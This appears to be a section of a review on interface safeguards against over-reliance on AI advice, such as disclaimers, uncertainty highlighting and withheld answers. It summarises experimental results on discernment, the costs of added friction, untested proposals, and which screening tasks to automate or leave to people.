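A disclaimer is the easiest safeguard to add, since a developer can put the same line in every answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, each time answering by themselves before seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability.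 The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer.

The figures below are for the LSAT questions, where the advice was right half the time. They cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

| Form of advice | Switched to the AI when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
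| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious. They followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often, but they also followed right advice 14 points less often. Compared with the group given ordinary advice, they took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's choices about when to follow the AI. This is surprising, because a disclaimer under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which contained everything they needed to check the advice. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), came from two questions, and did not recur with the jars.

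Removing the answer had a different effect in each task. On the LSAT questions, discernment rose from 10 points to 21, though the improvement was not significant. With the jars, people had to do the last step of the calculation to find out what the AI was recommending, and many didn't. If "following" means moving at least halfway towards the AI's estimate, their discernment fell from 19 points to zero. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw ordinary advice.

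Highlighting may also have made people misjudge their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlighting gained more confidence after a wrong choice about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. With the disclaimer, people who followed the AI gained less confidence when its advice was wrong.

### Friction that people avoid or stop noticing

A design that works in an experiment may still fail in the workplace because people dislike extra effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more thought and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking tend to benefit more from cognitive forcing, so such designs may be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests.

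Employers have their own reasons to remove steps that slow people down. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that companies often buy AI to speed up work, and that a rival product without the extra steps will look better. If a grant screener spends 30 more seconds on each of 200 proposals, the screening takes an hour and 40 minutes longer. A funder might accept that to avoid rejecting good proposals, but a manager who counts only the number of proposals screened will see a drop in output.

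The benefits may also fade once a reminder to verify is no longer new. After a thousand answers, people may dismiss it without reading it, as they do with other repeated warnings. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites evidence of "alert fatigue" among doctors and notes that forcing can make automation bias worse. De Jong adds that people who reflect only when the software prompts them may not learn to do so on their own.

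A 20-minute study can't show which of these effects would be stronger over a year. People might also get faster at checking as they learn where an AI tends to go wrong. An employer could find out by including a few cases with known answers in the normal workload and tracking discernment from month to month.

Links may stay useful for longer than reminders. Readers can follow a link when they want to check a claim and ignore it when they have no doubts, while a compulsory delay holds everyone up for the same time on every case. However, no long-term experiment covered here has compared links with reminders.

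### Safeguards still at the proposal stage

Researchers have suggested many refinements without testing them. Kim and colleagues propose putting sources above the explanation, so that readers see them before the explanation satisfies them. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially common, which might keep people from ignoring them. They also suggest marking high-confidence words in green, to balance the red. That could lead readers to trust false statements the model generates with high confidence.

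Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often failed to reduce automation bias or make decisions more accurate. They recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the answer independently. The review has less evidence for this recommendation than for the finding that explanations often fail, and the recommendation still needs to be tested in experiments.

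Interfaces could also adapt to the case or the person. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that explain alternative answers only when the AI's confidence is low. This would save effort on easy cases, but it requires a reliable measure of confidence, which the paper notes is still hard to produce for language models. An interface that adapts to the person has to estimate that person's competence, and de Jong asks whether the system, the employer or the worker should decide who gets extra prompts. A new screener might learn from having to justify every decision, while an experienced one might resent it.

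### Tasks to automate, and tasks to leave to people

Sometimes no interface is worth building, because the person or the AI would do better alone. On Bo and colleagues' LSAT questions, people were right 36.0% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 46.1% afterwards. The AI was right 50% of the time, so people would have done better on average by accepting all its answers. If they had always known whether to trust themselves or the AI, they would have reached 62.1%. The gap shows how much accuracy a team can lose by choosing badly between two answers, though the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy and chosen hard questions.

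The case for automation gets stronger as the AI improves. In the house-price experiment, people who saw evidence on every price agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its recommendation. Their agreement was 6.6 percentage points lower when the AI was right and 20.6 points lower when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the plain recommendation would give better results once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if people found the right price for every extra wrong answer they rejected.

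Accuracy is not the only consideration, however. A rejected applicant may still need a person who can review the decision, and people who stop making judgements may lose the ability to make them. Ibrahim and colleagues consider it a minor loss if calculators make people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and which people use for reasoning and judgement in general.

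A funder could divide the work by how easily someone can check each part. Software could confirm that an application is complete and that the budget adds up. A language model could find the passages about the team's experience and link to them. Screeners could judge originality themselves, without an AI recommendation they couldn't check.
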